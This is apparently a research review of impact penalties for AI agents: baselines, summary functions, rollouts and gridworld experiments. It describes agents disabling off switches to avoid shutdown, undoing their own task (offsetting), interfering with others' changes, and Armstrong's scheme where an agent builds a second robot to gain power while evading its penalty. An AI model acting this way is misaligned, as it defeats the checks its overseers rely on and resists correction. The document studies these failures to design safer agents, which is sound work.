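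Bending also stops gains from cancelling losses. Suppose the action that cut off 30 of the 200 states in the earlier example also opens up 30 others. The signed average is zero, but max(d, 0) gives 0.15 and |d| gives 0.3, because both functions apply to each state before the averaging. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about penalizing a drop in the agent's overall control of its surroundings. An agent that destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place might have as much control as before, so the penalty would not count the loss.

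Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue for max(d, 0) where the designer does know what people value. They define harm as how much better off a person would have been under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off. Benefit is the reverse. For example, there might be two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with both, so both have the same signed difference from no treatment, 30 percentage points. But only the second does harm under this definition, because 10% of the patients given it die but would have recovered untreated.

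Richens and colleagues prove that the signed difference always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an agent that maximizes it will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. They propose subtracting an extra λ times the harm, which gives the two treatments scores of 0.8 and 0.7 when λ is 1. Applying this to a model of trial data for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, they found a dose that cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. Unlike an agent with only a task reward and an impact penalty, an agent with this objective still earns full credit for making a patient better off than the default would. That is reasonable when the task is to improve the patient's health, and it requires a utility function for the patient.

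### What each summary function costs

With a max(d, 0) penalty, the default determines whether an action counts as harming someone or merely failing to help them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility to make this distinction and gives the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The customer has harmed the waiter if the default is that the waiter receives a tip, but not in a country where nobody expects one. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for instance in cases of euthanasia, and so reach different verdicts about harm. The agent needs one default in advance, and if the designer picks a harmful noop, the agent may do that much harm without penalty.

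max(d, 0) also penalizes some improvements. When it measures losses in reachability, a permanent improvement counts as a loss because the agent can no longer reach the unimproved states. But it does not penalize gains that should worry a designer, such as the extra options an agent has after disabling its off switch.

The |d| function does penalize those gains, but it also penalizes welcome ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost alongside its other work. The agent should capture the carbon dioxide, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

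Repairs show the difference between the functions most clearly. Suppose the agent breaks the vase and later mends it, in a static world with the stepwise baseline and no discounting. The signed penalty totals zero because the repair subtracts the β that the breakage added. Under max(d, 0), the total is β because the breakage adds β and the repair adds nothing. Under |d|, the breakage and the repair each add β, for a total of 2β, so the agent would do better to leave the vase broken.

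The choice of function can't make up for poorly chosen values. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. It may choose a reaction with a small amount of toxic waste over one with a larger amount of harmless waste. Both reactions add waste, so max(d, 0) and |d| give the same result here. A designer could weight each kind of waste by the harm it does, but would then have to know which kinds are harmful, and the penalty was supposed to reduce the need to list them.

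Some statisticians object to any utility that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Gelman and Mikhaeil use Russian roulette as their example. A player has a 5/6 chance of surviving the first gun and a 6/7 chance of surviving the second. Suppose a decision-maker counts only players who would survive the chosen gun but not the other, and gives those saved by the second gun half the weight of those saved by the first. If the two outcomes are independent, 1/7 of all players would survive only the second gun, and 5/42 would survive only the first. Half of 1/7 is less than 5/42, so the decision-maker picks the first gun, which kills more people.

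Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that such a rule can be reasonable elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between pretrial release and cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest in 1/7 of cases and causes one in 5/42 of cases. A judge might well give the arrests that bail causes twice the weight of those it prevents, and so choose release even though it leads to slightly more arrests overall.

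They also prove that these preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, provided that each outcome is described by the decision together with what would have happened under every alternative. A max(d, 0) or |d| penalty is therefore not incoherent merely because it refers to a counterfactual. However, the default must stay the same across the actions being compared. Koch and colleagues give three lotteries with equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. An agent that compares each lottery only with the one it would turn down can therefore have cyclic preferences. With a single default for all the available actions, each action gets one score, so preferences cannot be cyclic. The stepwise baseline meets this condition at any given step, although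 the default changes between steps.

Bending the penalty also makes it harder to estimate. Koch and colleagues report an earlier result that only utilities that add up separate terms for each potential outcome can be estimated without knowing how the same person's outcomes under different decisions are related. A signed penalty qualifies because estimating it requires only the average harm with the agent and the average harm without it, which separate trials can supply. Estimating max(d, 0) or |d| generally requires knowing whether the patients who died under a treatment are the same ones who would have lived without it, which no trial can observe directly.

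## Comparing with the starting state or with a world without the agent

Unlike a difference reward, an impact penalty gives an agent a reason to make the world resemble the baseline, because the penalty shrinks as the actual state comes closer to the baseline state. The agent may therefore prevent changes it had no part in if the baseline is the starting state, or undo the work it was built to do if the baseline is the world without the agent.

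### The sushi on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues' first paper introduced the gridworld with the sushi on a conveyor belt to show interference. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt by stepping into its square. The sushi has nothing to do with the task, so the designer wants the agent to leave it alone.

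Suppose this world has 100 states, all reachable from the start, and the dish is uneaten in 60 of them. Once the person has eaten, the agent can't reach any of those 60, so relative reachability without discounting is 0.6 against the starting-state baseline. Suppose also that an agent that takes the dish off the belt could push it back on later. It would lose only the states in which the dish was nearer the beginning of the belt. If there are 10 of those, the deviation is 0.1. With β = 10, the penalty is 6 points for every step after the meal, but only 1 point for a step with the dish out of the person's reach.

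Under the inaction baseline, the meal adds no penalty, because the person eats in the idle world too and the 60 states are unreachable in both worlds. An agent that took the dish could reach 50 states that are unreachable in the idle world. The penalty for this is 5 points a step under |d| and zero under max(d, 0), so the agent doesn't gain by taking the food in either case.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world as they want it, while the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it that way. Even a clock is a problem for the starting-state baseline, because its hands keep moving away from where they started.

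In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define a test for interference. They set the task reward to zero and choose a default policy, such as always taking the noop. If another policy then scores higher than the default, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the example above, because an idle agent loses 6 points a step after the meal, while an agent that takes the dish loses 1.

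The test covers little of what happens once the agent has a task, as Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, pointed out to Victoria Krakovna in an interview. It specifies which policy the penalty should rank first when there is no task reward, but not how the penalty should rank the others, and an agent with a task will choose one of the others. Krakovna agreed, and described the definition as the best precise one so far rather than the final answer.

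### The vase that goes back on the belt

In the second gridworld, Vase, the same belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and then stay put.

In the inaction baseline, nobody rescues the vase, so it breaks. If the agent rescues it, the actual world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase survives. Once the agent has its 50 points for the rescue, it can remove the difference by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

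With unreachability and a discount of 0.99 a step, the agent can reduce its total penalty by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Suppose the vase in the idle world has already broken, and the agent would need four steps to break the rescued one by returning it to the belt and letting it ride to the end. The broken state then has a reachability of 0.99⁴, about 0.961, so the deviation is 0.039. With β = 10, the agent loses 0.39 points for each step that the vase is safe, or 5.9 points over fifteen steps. If it puts the vase back immediately, it loses about 0.6 points in total.

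Without discounting, a state four steps away counts the same as the agent's current state, so unreachability is zero after the rescue and the agent has no penalty to avoid by breaking the vase. Undiscounted relative reachability with max(d, 0) gives the same result. With |d|, the agent is still penalized, because it can reach states with an intact vase that are unreachable in the idle world.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna recalled that in the first version of the Vase test, the agent learned to put the vase on and off the belt, collecting the reward each time. The fix, which Krakovna called hacky, made sure the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. The agent still gets the reward for rescuing the vase and loses none of it if the vase breaks afterwards, which has made Krakovna less enthusiastic about the test.

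### Three baselines and three deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They trained each agent by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run reward for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. They also varied the discounting and the summary function, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had trouble converging.

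| Gridworld | Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Starting state | No interference | 0, interferes | 0, interferes |
| Sushi | Inaction or stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | Starting state | Performs well | Performs well | Performs well |
| Vase | Inaction | 0 if discounted; no offsetting if undiscounted | Offsets, except undiscounted with max(d, 0) | Offsets with \|d\|; mixed with max(d, 0) |
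| Vase | Stepwise inaction | Performs well | Performs well | Performs well |
| Box | Any of the three | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. It had no reason to touch the sushi and knocked it off only some of the time, because both routes to the goal were equally short. The penalties therefore caused the failures in these two worlds. Adding relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the Sushi score from 0.8 to 0.

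In Box, the agent with no penalty scored 0, so the penalty had to correct a fault in the task reward. Only penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility did so.

The agent penalized for unreachability with the starting-state baseline left the sushi alone, which seems to be an exception to the argument about interference. But it can't restore the starting state of that world whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 throughout. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the experiments, compares this to a penalty for each movement. Such a penalty encourages the agent to hurry to the goal and gives it no reason to go near the dish. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called the result an artefact of the gridworld. If saving the sushi did keep the starting state reachable, the unreachability penalty would probably cause interference too.

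In Vase, some undiscounted penalties avoided offsetting because they don't count any change that the agent could reverse, however long the reversal would take. A robot with such a penalty could leave a kitchen in a mess without being penalized, as long as it could tidy up. Attainable utility with max(d, 0) avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning rather than to the measure. Every penalty with |d| led to offsetting under the inaction baseline.

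Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of agent, which planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world. They measured deviation by attainable utility, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions, and changed one design choice at a time. The agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person when given the starting-state baseline, and rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt when given the inaction baseline. This agreement is some evidence that the baselines create the incentives, rather than one learning method, though both groups used tiny worlds built to expose these behaviours.

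### The off switch

Shutdown is also a change that other people make, so a penalty that encourages an agent to interfere with such changes could encourage it to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues designed the off-switch gridworld to test this. The agent has two steps to disable the switch before it is shut down. It can't reach its goal in that time, so the best outcome for the designer is that the agent accepts shutdown and fails the task.

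Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in this world with the inaction baseline. With relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch under max(d, 0) but not under |d|. With unreachability, it left the switch alone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that hides from the people who want to correct it, behavior that a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage.

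None of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues paired with the inaction baseline behaved well in all four worlds. The versions of relative reachability and attainable utility under which the agent left the off switch alone used |d|, and all of those led to offsetting in Vase. With undiscounted relative reachability and max(d, 0), the agent avoided offsetting but disabled the switch. Unreachability failed in Box. None of the penalties they paired with the starting-state baseline behaved well in all four worlds either. They had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline.

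The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, none of the penalties with that baseline led the agent to disable the switch, "probably because this is an irreversible action". In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the agent with that baseline did disable it. There is good reason to expect the second result, because the agent is on in the starting state and could still pursue many goals, so a shutdown counts as an enormous loss.

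The difference may come from how the penalties treat the end of an episode. Turner and colleagues' agents compared goals as they would stand several steps later, after the shutdown had happened. Krakovna and colleagues penalized the agent at each step, and a shutdown ended the episode. They also observed that the difference between penalizing losses and penalizing all changes disappeared in a similar gridworld where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. This also suggests that such details matter.

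### An absent agent and an idle one

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world without the AI, while most later baselines include an idle agent. This difference can be large enough to reverse the agent's incentive, though Lindner and colleagues call it slight.

Suppose a hospital switches on a delivery robot while it is standing in a doorway. If it stays there, staff have to go round by another corridor and ten patients are seen late. If it moves aside, no patient is late, and none would have been late without the robot. Let the deviation be the difference in the number of late patients, with β = 1:

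| Robot's choice | Late patients | Penalty with \|d\|, idle baseline | Penalty with \|d\|, absent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the doorway | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Move aside | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The door is also blocked in the idle world, so the idle baseline penalizes the robot for moving but not for staying. With max(d, 0), the robot gets no penalty for either. Only the absent baseline gives it a reason to clear the door.

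People's reliance on an agent has a similar effect. Suppose a porter used to deliver medicines on the ward, and the hospital moved the porter to another building when it bought the robot. If the robot now idles all day, twelve patients miss a dose. If the hospital had never bought it, the porter would have delivered all twelve. The robot can therefore miss every delivery without penalty under the idle baseline, because the patients miss the same doses in the world used for comparison, whereas the absent baseline counts all twelve missed doses as a loss.

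The absent baseline has a drawback too. In the world without the robot, the porter still works on the ward, so the penalty includes the porter's move, which the hospital decided on. The robot could even reduce this part of the penalty by working so badly that the hospital brought the porter back. Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box prevents such reactions when an AI's existence can stay secret, but the ward's staff will know about a robot they depend on.

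*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) and the discussion below it liken the idle baseline to never deploying the agent. (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum.) If the agent is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. That reasoning works for the idle baseline only if nobody has changed their plans because the agent is there. In the hospital, people have changed their plans, so patients fare differently with an idle robot than they would if the robot had never been bought.

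Both baselines also become harder to interpret over time. Krakovna pointed out in the AXRP interview that an agent that works continuously is compared with a world in which it has never acted, and that this world grows steadily less like the present one. After ten years, the hospital without the robot might have a new building and different staff, so the robot's penalty would depend on a forecast of a hospital that nobody has seen.

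### Doing nothing as a language model

A gridworld has a noop because its designers put one there. For a system that produces text, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests using an empty string. Another noop action it describes is ChatGPT's stock reply that it isn't designed for a certain kind of conversation. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, an empty reply might lead them to assume a fault and try again, while a refusal might lead them to conclude that the combination is dangerous. If the model didn't exist, they might have asked a pharmacist instead.

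For a model that operates software, issuing no command is probably the nearest thing to a noop. With that default, the agent that filled in the Philadelphia police form would have left it unsent. But if a model has already started a program that runs by itself, issuing no command lets the program continue, whereas there would be no program if the model had never been deployed.

An empty output also makes every useful answer look like a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein's own baseline had this problem, since a coherent message is strong evidence that somebody switched the AI on. They suggest putting a substitute in the box, such as a person or a simple chatbot, to send a message whenever the AI is off, so that both worlds contain a message. Because this would give the AI a reason to imitate the substitute perfectly, they also compare only cases in which the advice turned out well.

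Their example is a choice among a thousand stocks. If the AI is on, it recommends one, and if it is off, the box recommends one at random. After a year, the owners announce whether the recommended stock did better than all the others. The AI's penalty depends on how much a world where it gave good advice differs from a world where a random pick was lucky, given the same announcement in both. The AI can therefore make a good recommendation much more likely without being penalized for the success itself. This shows that the default for a system that answers questions can be an ordinary answer instead of silence, though it does not make the advice safe in other respects.

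### Closing the door

In their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting as a fault, and the stepwise inaction baseline removes it by replacing only the agent's last action. Their 2020 paper describes a case in which the designer wants offsetting. An agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

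Suppose the agent loses 1 point of time by closing the door, a broken vase has a deviation of 1, and β is 5. In the idle world, the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that leaves the door open loses 5 points for each step after the vase falls, so it does better to close the door and lose 1 point. The stepwise baseline gives it no such reason to close the door. With a forecast of later effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty, because the vase breaks by default once the door is open.

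Closing the door undoes the agent's own earlier action, just as putting the rescued vase back on the belt does. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how the undone action relates to the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and nobody wants a draught in the house, whereas the vase's survival is the purpose of the rescue. A baseline state doesn't record which effects were wanted, so neither inaction baseline can distinguish the two cases. The 2020 paper nevertheless recommends the inaction baseline over the stepwise one, because it at least gives the agent a reason to prevent delayed harm.

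Naiff and Goel add that timing matters. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again, and they think even unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it comes soon after the action. Undoing something years later is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If an agent built a footbridge and a school has since opened on the far side, removing the bridge would return the river to its baseline state but cut off the pupils. As a compromise, they discuss comparing the agent's plan with inaction over the same limited number of steps. The agent could then offset its effects only within that window, but it would not be penalized for harm that appears later.

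### Rewarding the finished task

If the inaction baseline allows both kinds of offsetting, something else has to prevent the unwanted kind. The 2020 paper uses the task reward for this. A designer can't list everything the agent should avoid, but should be able to describe what counts as completing the task. The agent would therefore receive its reward in every state where the task is complete. In Vase, it would receive 1 point for each step with the vase intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue.

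In the earlier calculation, the agent lost 0.39 points a step while the vase was safe. The new reward adds 1 point a step, so the agent keeps the vase safe. This works only while the reward for each step exceeds the penalty, which with a deviation of 0.039 means a β below about 25. Above that, the agent would still do better to let the vase break, and the designer would have to raise the reward.

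One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections is that a state in which the task is complete can still contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore them. A large one-off reward can do the same, so the problem isn't specific to rewarding the agent at every step. But a designer who needs the reward to outweigh the incentive to offset will tend to set it higher than the task alone would require.

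They also point out that many tasks have no set of states that marks them as finished. For example, a robot that keeps a warehouse in order or drives people around all day earns its reward bit by bit. The proposal offers little guidance to the designer of such a robot.

Their last objection is that rewarding the agent at every step gives it a new reason to disable an off switch. With a one-off reward, the agent has nothing more to earn once it has rescued the vase. If it earns 1 point a step, it loses 10 points if it is switched off with ten steps left. The designer could use |d| to discourage the agent from disabling the switch, but under the inaction baseline |d| also strengthens the incentive to offset. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem is unsolved and that impact measures need a new baseline that prevents unwanted offsetting but still allows the agent to close the door.

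In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the further difficulty that people want a cure for cancer because patients will live longer and do things with the extra years. Those effects are absent from the idle world, so the agent is penalized for them unless the task reward also covers them, and nobody could list them all. The designer would want the agent to leave these effects alone but clean up any pollution from making the drug. Krakovna agreed that the two kinds of effect are hard to separate and thought the penalty might need some information about human preferences.

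Vika suggests that designers who can't change the reward in this way restart the idle world from the agent's current state each time the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the idle world begins with the vase off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. On the way to the shop, the agent receives no reward until it arrives, so the idle world still has a closed door and an intact vase, and the agent has a reason to shut the door as it leaves.

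This keeps the reward one-off, which avoids the new incentive to resist shutdown, but it depends on rewards being rare. If the agent earned a small reward for every step towards the shop, the idle world would restart with the door already open. With a reward at every step, the restarted baseline is the same as the stepwise inaction baseline, so the agent would again leave the door open.

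## Replacing only the agent's last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline as part of *attainable utility preservation*, the method that uses their attainable utility measure as a penalty. For each auxiliary goal, let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The penalty for the action adds up the gaps over all the goals:

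penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)|

Without the absolute value, each term would be a one-step difference reward with the noop as its default action and an auxiliary goal in place of world utility.

Turner and colleagues wanted an agent to receive no penalty for doing nothing and to be penalized only once for a change it makes. They also wanted to leave room for people to respond. In the footbridge example, the bridge and the school both become part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent has no reason to remove the bridge.

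Auxiliary rewards can be any size, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, noop) before multiplying it by a weight λ, which corresponds to β. This scaling limits how large λ can usefully be. In four of their five gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward. Before scaling, the penalty for that last step equals the divisor, so the agent's total for the step is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

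As few as five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. Only the full version of the method, which combines the stepwise baseline, |d| and a forecast of later effects, produced the best outcome in all five gridworlds.

### One payment for each change

Suppose a designer scores five steps in a static world. At the first step, the agent pushes a chair into a doorway, which is a change of size 1. It can leave the chair there or move it back at the second step.

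| Baseline | Chair stays in the doorway | Agent moves it back at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, with \|d\| | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2 |

Under the inaction baseline, clearing the doorway lowers the agent's penalty by 4. Under the stepwise baseline, it raises the penalty by 1, because the doorway would now stay blocked if the agent did nothing. For the same reason, agents with the stepwise baseline left the rescued vase alone in the Vase experiment, and |d| discouraged the agent from mending the broken vase in the earlier example.

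The stepwise total would still be 1 if the chair stayed in the doorway for 500 steps, so no value of β will make the undiscounted penalty depend on how long a nuisance lasts.

### Damage that comes later

If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it to the edge, the vase is still intact at the end of that step. It would also be intact if the agent had done nothing, so directly comparing the two states shows no damage. The vase breaks two steps later, but by then it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the comparison again shows no damage.

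Attainable utility covers more of the future than a comparison of vases, because each Q_i includes future reward, but it can still miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point a step, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points, so disabling the switch should carry a penalty of about 250. They calculate that the penalty at the first step is only 1. Idling for one step barely lowers the reward the agent can attain, because it could still stay on by disabling the switch at the second step. Their agent without a forecast did disable the switch, except when λ was above 1.

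The remedy is to compare *inaction rollouts*, the sequences of states that follow if the agent does nothing from a given state on. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. In the belt example, the vase breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second, so the agent receives a penalty for the damage when it puts the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, the ninth in their experiments. This is simple, but it misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead give each state a *rollout value*, which covers the whole sequence:

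RV(s_t) = (1 − γ) · [V(s_t) + γ · V(s_{t+1}) + γ² · V(s_{t+2}) + …]

V is the value of a state for one goal, and s_{t+1}, s_{t+2} and so on are the states in the rollout from s_t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. For each goal, the deviation measure then applies max(d, 0) or |d| to the difference d between the two rollout values, as it did before to the difference between the plain values.

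Suppose γ is 0.99, and V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. The vase on the belt is whole for two states and broken afterwards, so its rollout value is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.02. In the baseline rollout the vase stays whole and the value is 1. The loss is therefore 0.98, whereas the plain comparison gave zero. In general, damage that arrives n steps later is weighted by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is less than 1% at 500 steps, so a designer who cares about slow damage needs a γ very close to 1.

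In a world without chance, the designer doesn't have to add up the sequence each time. If I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing, then

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

(The version printed in the paper multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which doesn't match the sum.) In a static world, I(s) is s, so RV equals V and the figures for the chair stay the same.

Rollouts require a model of how the world changes when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model in their gridworlds. Their recursive calculation also assumes that the environment is deterministic. Their version of the off-switch world wasn't, so they had no results there for the stepwise baseline.

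### A vase held over an edge

The chair example showed what happens when the agent repairs damage already done. A danger that the agent has created but can still avert is harder to handle. Suppose an agent picks up a vase from a table and holds it over the edge of a balcony. The agent must act at every step to keep hold of the vase. If it does nothing, it lets go and the vase breaks within that step. Let the harm be 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, with β = 10 and γ = 0.99. The table shows the points the agent loses at each step, so negative numbers are gains.

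| Penalty | Move the vase over the edge | Hold it for one more step | Put it back on the table | Let go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, no rollouts | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Signed, with rollouts | 9.9 | −0.1 | −10 | 0 |
| max(d, 0), with rollouts | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| \|d\|, with rollouts | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

With a signed penalty and no rollouts, the agent receives no penalty for putting the vase in danger. It then gains 10 points at every step for not dropping the vase, because the baseline at each step contains a broken vase. Over 100 steps, it would gain 1,000 points, more than the reward for most tasks.

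With rollouts, the agent loses 9.9 points when it moves the vase over the edge, because the vase breaks in the rollout from that state. Holding on then earns very little, since the vase breaks in both rollouts and holding on only delays the break by one step. If the designer compares the rollouts at a single later step, as Turner and colleagues do, holding on earns nothing. With the discounted formula, it earns 0.1 points a step. If the agent holds the vase forever, these gains, discounted to the first step, total 9.9 points and exactly offset the initial loss, so the agent can no longer make a net gain by endangering the vase.

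The refund isn't a coincidence. Let h(s) be the harm in a state. If the agent's own rewards are discounted by the same γ as the rollouts and the episode never ends, the signed differences between rollouts add up to

(1 − γ) · [h(s_1) + γ · h(s_2) + γ² · h(s_3) + …] − C

where C is the rollout harm of the idle world and is the same for every policy. The rest cancels because the rollout used as the baseline at one step is the continuation of the actual state's rollout at the step before. The earlier section on defaults reached the same expression for a static world without rollouts. With rollouts it also holds in a changing one. A signed stepwise penalty then ranks policies exactly as a plain penalty on harm does. Rollouts would likewise repair the one-step difference rewards in the depot, where van 7 got no credit for parcels that van 8 delivered an hour later.

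However, a plain penalty on harm encourages interference, so designers replace the difference d with max(d, 0) or |d|. Either change removes the credit the agent would get for keeping the vase from falling. Under max(d, 0), the agent loses 9.9 points for moving the vase over the edge and nothing more for letting go. Under |d|, it is penalized 10 points for putting the vase back and nothing for dropping it. Both penalties give the agent a reason to leave the vase on the table, but if the task requires carrying it along the balcony, neither gives the agent a reason to hold on.

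The open front door posed the same problem, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer the inaction baseline in their 2020 paper. In this example, the vase would still be on the table if the agent had never acted. Under the inaction baseline, the agent therefore gets no penalty while it holds the vase and a 10-point penalty for every step after the vase breaks.

No choice of bend would give the stepwise baseline the missing incentive without side effects of its own. The penalty depends only on the previous and current states, which don't record who put the vase over the edge. An agent that caught a vase someone else had knocked over would therefore face the same penalty as one that had created the danger. A designer who wants to reward the agent that created the danger for holding on, without rewarding agents in general for interfering, needs a baseline that takes more of the history into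 account.

### Paying to limit one's own options

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent could do, which the agent can change without changing what it actually does. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that because the penalty depends on actions the agent might take in the future, the agent can reduce it by restricting those actions. An agent that would give something up now to limit its own later choices is called *time-inconsistent*.

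Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which is worth 0.9ⁿ to an agent n steps away. The agent starts seven steps from the button. Its route to its real goal takes it to one step from the button, then back to seven steps away. It never intends to press the button, but its ability to press it rises and then falls. With |d|, the deviations add up to 0.84 under the stepwise baseline and 2.27 under the starting-state and inaction baselines, which are the same here because the world is static.

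Suppose the agent can first fit itself with a device that delays any press of the button until seven steps after it decides to press. It is then seven steps from a press everywhere on this route, so its ability stays at 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and the deviation is zero under all three baselines. With β = 10, the agent would give up as much as 8.4 points of task reward to get the device under the stepwise baseline, and as much as 22.7 under either of the other two.

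Changing the baseline therefore doesn't solve the problem, which arises because the deviation measure depends on what the agent could achieve if it tried. A penalty on facts about the world, such as the number of broken vases, gives the agent no reason to install the device unless the device itself affects those facts.

Such an agent is arguably not inconsistent. If the description of each state includes whether the device is fitted, the agent prefers states with the device to states without it, and that preference need not change over time. The agent fits the device whether or not we call it inconsistent. Not every restriction is bad, since an agent that actually can't press the button quickly has less power than one that can. A restriction is a problem when it limits the agent only in the imagined case where it pursues the auxiliary goal, and leaves it free in practice.

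### Building another agent

A second agent can provide a restriction of that kind. Armstrong's *Appendix* to the argument, also from 2020, describes a robot that must get a blue button pressed at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. The designer wants to keep the robot from gaining this power, so the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting. Moving towards or away from a teleporter changes how soon the robot could reach the red button. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

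The robot can also build a second robot from parts within its reach. It stays two moves from a teleporter while building, so its own ability doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then takes the noop forever. The stepwise baseline compares each action with the noop, so the penalty is zero from then on. Meanwhile, the second robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. In this example, the plan is worthwhile if walking to the button takes at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

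Van 7 is missing credit in the depot for the same reason, because a comparison that replaces only the latest action can't attribute another agent's current behaviour to the first agent's earlier actions. Wolpert and Tumer's clamping would include the second robot's behaviour, because that behaviour belongs to the first robot's effect set. A language model that starts a script and then issues no further commands would also avoid a plain stepwise penalty for what the script does next.

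In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that this defeats every deviation measure under the stepwise baseline, including the one that uses a list of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka. A commenter on the post replies that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, whether or not the agent builds anything, so a fair test would use a baseline with rollouts. In a rollout, the builder does nothing while the second robot keeps acting. If the second robot achieves any of the auxiliary goals, the builder is penalized for that when it finishes building. The commenter suggests including a goal that the second robot can't avoid achieving, such as reaching any state other than the one before it existed.

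Armstrong at first thought that a second agent could evade rollouts too. It would protect the builder's abilities as long as the builder behaved as it did in the rollout, and act without restriction otherwise. Armstrong corrected the argument after a reader, Gurkenglas, pointed out a flaw. If the builder is idle both in the rollout and in reality, the second agent can't tell the two apart, so it can never drop its restrictions.

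Armstrong's revised position is that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the second agent is created. This leaves some protection, but less than the designer intended. The first robot had to avoid gaining the ability to press the red button, while the second only has to avoid pressing it and can become as powerful as it likes in the meantime. Armstrong adds that the builder's penalty must be higher than the penalty for safe ways to do the task, and an intelligent second agent may be able to keep it lower.

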